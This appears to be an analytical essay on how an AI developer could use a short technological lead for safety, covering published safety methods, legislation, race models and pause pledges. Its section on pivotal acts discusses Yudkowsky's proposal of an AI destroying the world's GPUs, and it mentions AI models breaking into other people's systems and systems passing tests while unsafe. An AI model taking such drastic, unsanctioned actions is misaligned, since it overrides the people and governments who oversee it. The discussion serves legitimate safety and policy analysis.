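An inventor who can't stay ahead for long could try to make the followers safer. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is based on this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wants Anthropic to publish its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and to show that a careful company can succeed. He says the term doesn't mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

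Rivals can copy a safety promise quickly. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon pledged to do the same. Carrying out the promise has been slower. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises both commitments but reports that the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their secrets. A rival can also copy an ability and ignore the precaution that came with it, as DeepSeek did when it copied o1's reasoning but didn't leave the chain of thought untrained.

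The inventor of a new paradigm would have to work out whether it could describe the safety method without revealing the rest. With a planner like LeCun's, it could publish the tests, the examples of forbidden outcomes and perhaps the rule that recognises them, while keeping the world model secret. Rivals could use these only once they had built a planner of their own, so the inventor would keep most of its lead. If the safety came from the architecture itself, the inventor couldn't publish the method without revealing the invention.

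A free recipe also helps only if rivals want to use it. It would help most with companies that neglect safety work because it is slow and expensive, and least with anyone who considers the restrictions a defect.

### Bringing in governments

Governments can make every competitor wait, which no inventor can do, but they usually need longer than a few months to act. The EU's AI Act took more than three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. California's law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, took just under nine months from introduction to signature in 2025, but much of the argument had already taken place over a broader bill that the governor vetoed the year before.

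Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow. He wants companies to set common standards while lawmakers catch up, because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Voluntary agreements come faster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came 17 days after his September essay, but no court can enforce the accord.

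An existing law, SB 53, might not cover the new paradigm, because it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the brain-like system that Byrnes imagines would need about a five-thousandth of that. An inventor could save months by helping officials prepare rules that don't depend on the size of the training run, and could do this before having a discovery to keep secret.

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use, or sale. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a stricter bill, which would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

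Foreign rivals would remain under both proposals. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, and China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union was behind and had little reason to accept second place.

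An agreement would also get harder to keep over time. Gan assumes that both countries stop improving their AI but keep acquiring chips. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause catches up in 12 months, compared with 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months after two, so each country has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on. In Gan's worked example, monitoring is no longer worth its cost after about 19 months, or 25 if both countries also commit to the same verified safety research. These dates depend on made-up costs and benefits, but the shrinking response time would be a problem in any pause during which computing power keeps growing.

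### Using the system to stop others

Yudkowsky argues that even if the first inventor is careful, someone else will build a dangerous system a few months later. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says the leader must therefore use its AI for a *pivotal act*, something powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AI. His example is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, though he says this only illustrates the scale of action he means and isn't what he would do.

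This option has the worst timing, because a system capable enough to do this would be extremely dangerous if misaligned, and the inventor must be sure the system is aligned before the lead runs out. The plan could also shorten the lead. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that a company known to intend such an act would alarm its rivals and make cooperation much harder. Governments would also have a reason to seize the company before it acted.

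No company is known to have tried anything like it. Zvi notes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have exploited the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, but it chose Project Glasswing instead.

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* describes a milder version, in which a cautious company called Magma is about to build an AI able to transform the world. Magma may lose control of its system if it goes ahead, but a less careful company will probably go ahead instead if Magma holds back. Magma therefore uses the time it has to align its systems as well as it can, and then uses them to reduce the danger from everyone else. The systems could strengthen computer security, do more alignment research, detect dangerous projects and help governments enforce agreements. These uses need less power than a pivotal act, and Magma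 could stop if one went wrong, but they also need other people's cooperation, which takes time to get.

Gan's results depend heavily on whether the leader can end the danger from others. When both countries pause for 24 months and do safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first to finish removes the threat from the second, and 79% if the second carries on to the end. The percentages themselves mean little, because the model starts from very pessimistic assumptions about risk. But the difference between them supports Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's point that an inventor who makes only its own system safe may achieve very little.

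### How a race wears down caution

So far we have assumed that the inventor would spend its whole lead on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain why it might not. Each team in their model has a level of ability and chooses a level of care, $s$, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus $s$ finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

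A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team wins safely. The number $e$ is called *enmity*. When $e$ is 1, a team dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster, and when $e$ is 0, it doesn't mind which team wins safely.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The second team can win only by being less careful than the leader by at least $\Delta$, which would earn it about $s-\Delta$ points on average. Letting the leader win earns it $s(1-e)$. It therefore takes the risk whenever $s$ is greater than $\Delta/e$, and the leader, knowing this, is only as careful as

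$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

To turn this into months, suppose that complete safety would delay a team by a year.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if $e=1$ | Chance of disaster if $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

A lead shorter than the time needed for safety work can therefore be enough, if the rivals don't hate losing to each other too much. Greater trust between them can substitute for a longer lead. Armstrong and his colleagues also find that additional teams can increase the danger, and that it rises when teams know more about one another's abilities. The second finding counts against proposals that companies should publish their progress, though in this model a leader who is far enough ahead can safely disclose it.

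The model simplifies a lot by assuming that there is one prize and one round, and that complete care removes all risk, which nobody can promise for a new kind of AI. Real teams also disagree about how large the danger is, and the most optimistic one may cut corners even if it feels no enmity toward the others. The model fits 2023 fairly well, when Google and Microsoft rushed out chatbots they had barely tested. It fits the pauses of 2026 less well, because companies slowed down in the middle of a close race. But those pauses lasted weeks or a few months, and most came after the companies' AI models had broken into other people's systems or shown that they could.

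Some people conclude that a careful company shouldn't enter the race. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, also by Karnofsky, lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four kinds of helpful work, though Karnofsky acknowledges that many people worried about AI think such projects do more harm than good. Amodei says being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over the other companies, but admits it also speeds up the whole field.

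### Promises that depend on a lead

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. If rivals kept such a promise, a careful inventor would gain more time than any amount of secrecy could provide. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualify and how close they are, and it has not yet stopped competing with any project under this promise.

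Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the February 2026 version of its policy dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops without a lead, a careless one will take over. But the median leader on Epoch AI's index holds first place for about seven weeks, so Anthropic might almost never have a significant lead.

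The two promises could work quite well together, with the leader pausing and the follower declining to overtake. They fail if each company thinks it is nearly level with the other, and the leading companies have looked nearly level for most of 2026.

Anthropic has since done more than this policy seems to require by delaying its November training run even though it had no clear lead. Such a delay may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches notes.

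### The case that a few months are enough

In the optimistic case, an inventor could write the tests, secure its computers and agree on procedures with a government before the invention works. AI systems could do much of the remaining work. If the new paradigm really has a natural place for safety rules, as LeCun says, the inventor would use the lead to check a known method rather than to solve alignment from scratch, and six months is a reasonable time for such checks.

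A closed product gives an expected lead of about 12 months. Six months of testing followed by six weeks of security work would leave four and a half months. That is within the range of Greenblatt's Plan C if the product engineering is done alongside the safety work and no competitor is secretly close.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about whether the remaining safety work needs new discoveries. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risk very small, and he mostly asks companies to get better at things they already know how to do. Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Lifland and Yudkowsky are right, important parts of the problem still need discoveries that nobody can schedule, and an inventor who has done everything well could end the lead with a system that passes every test but is still unsafe.
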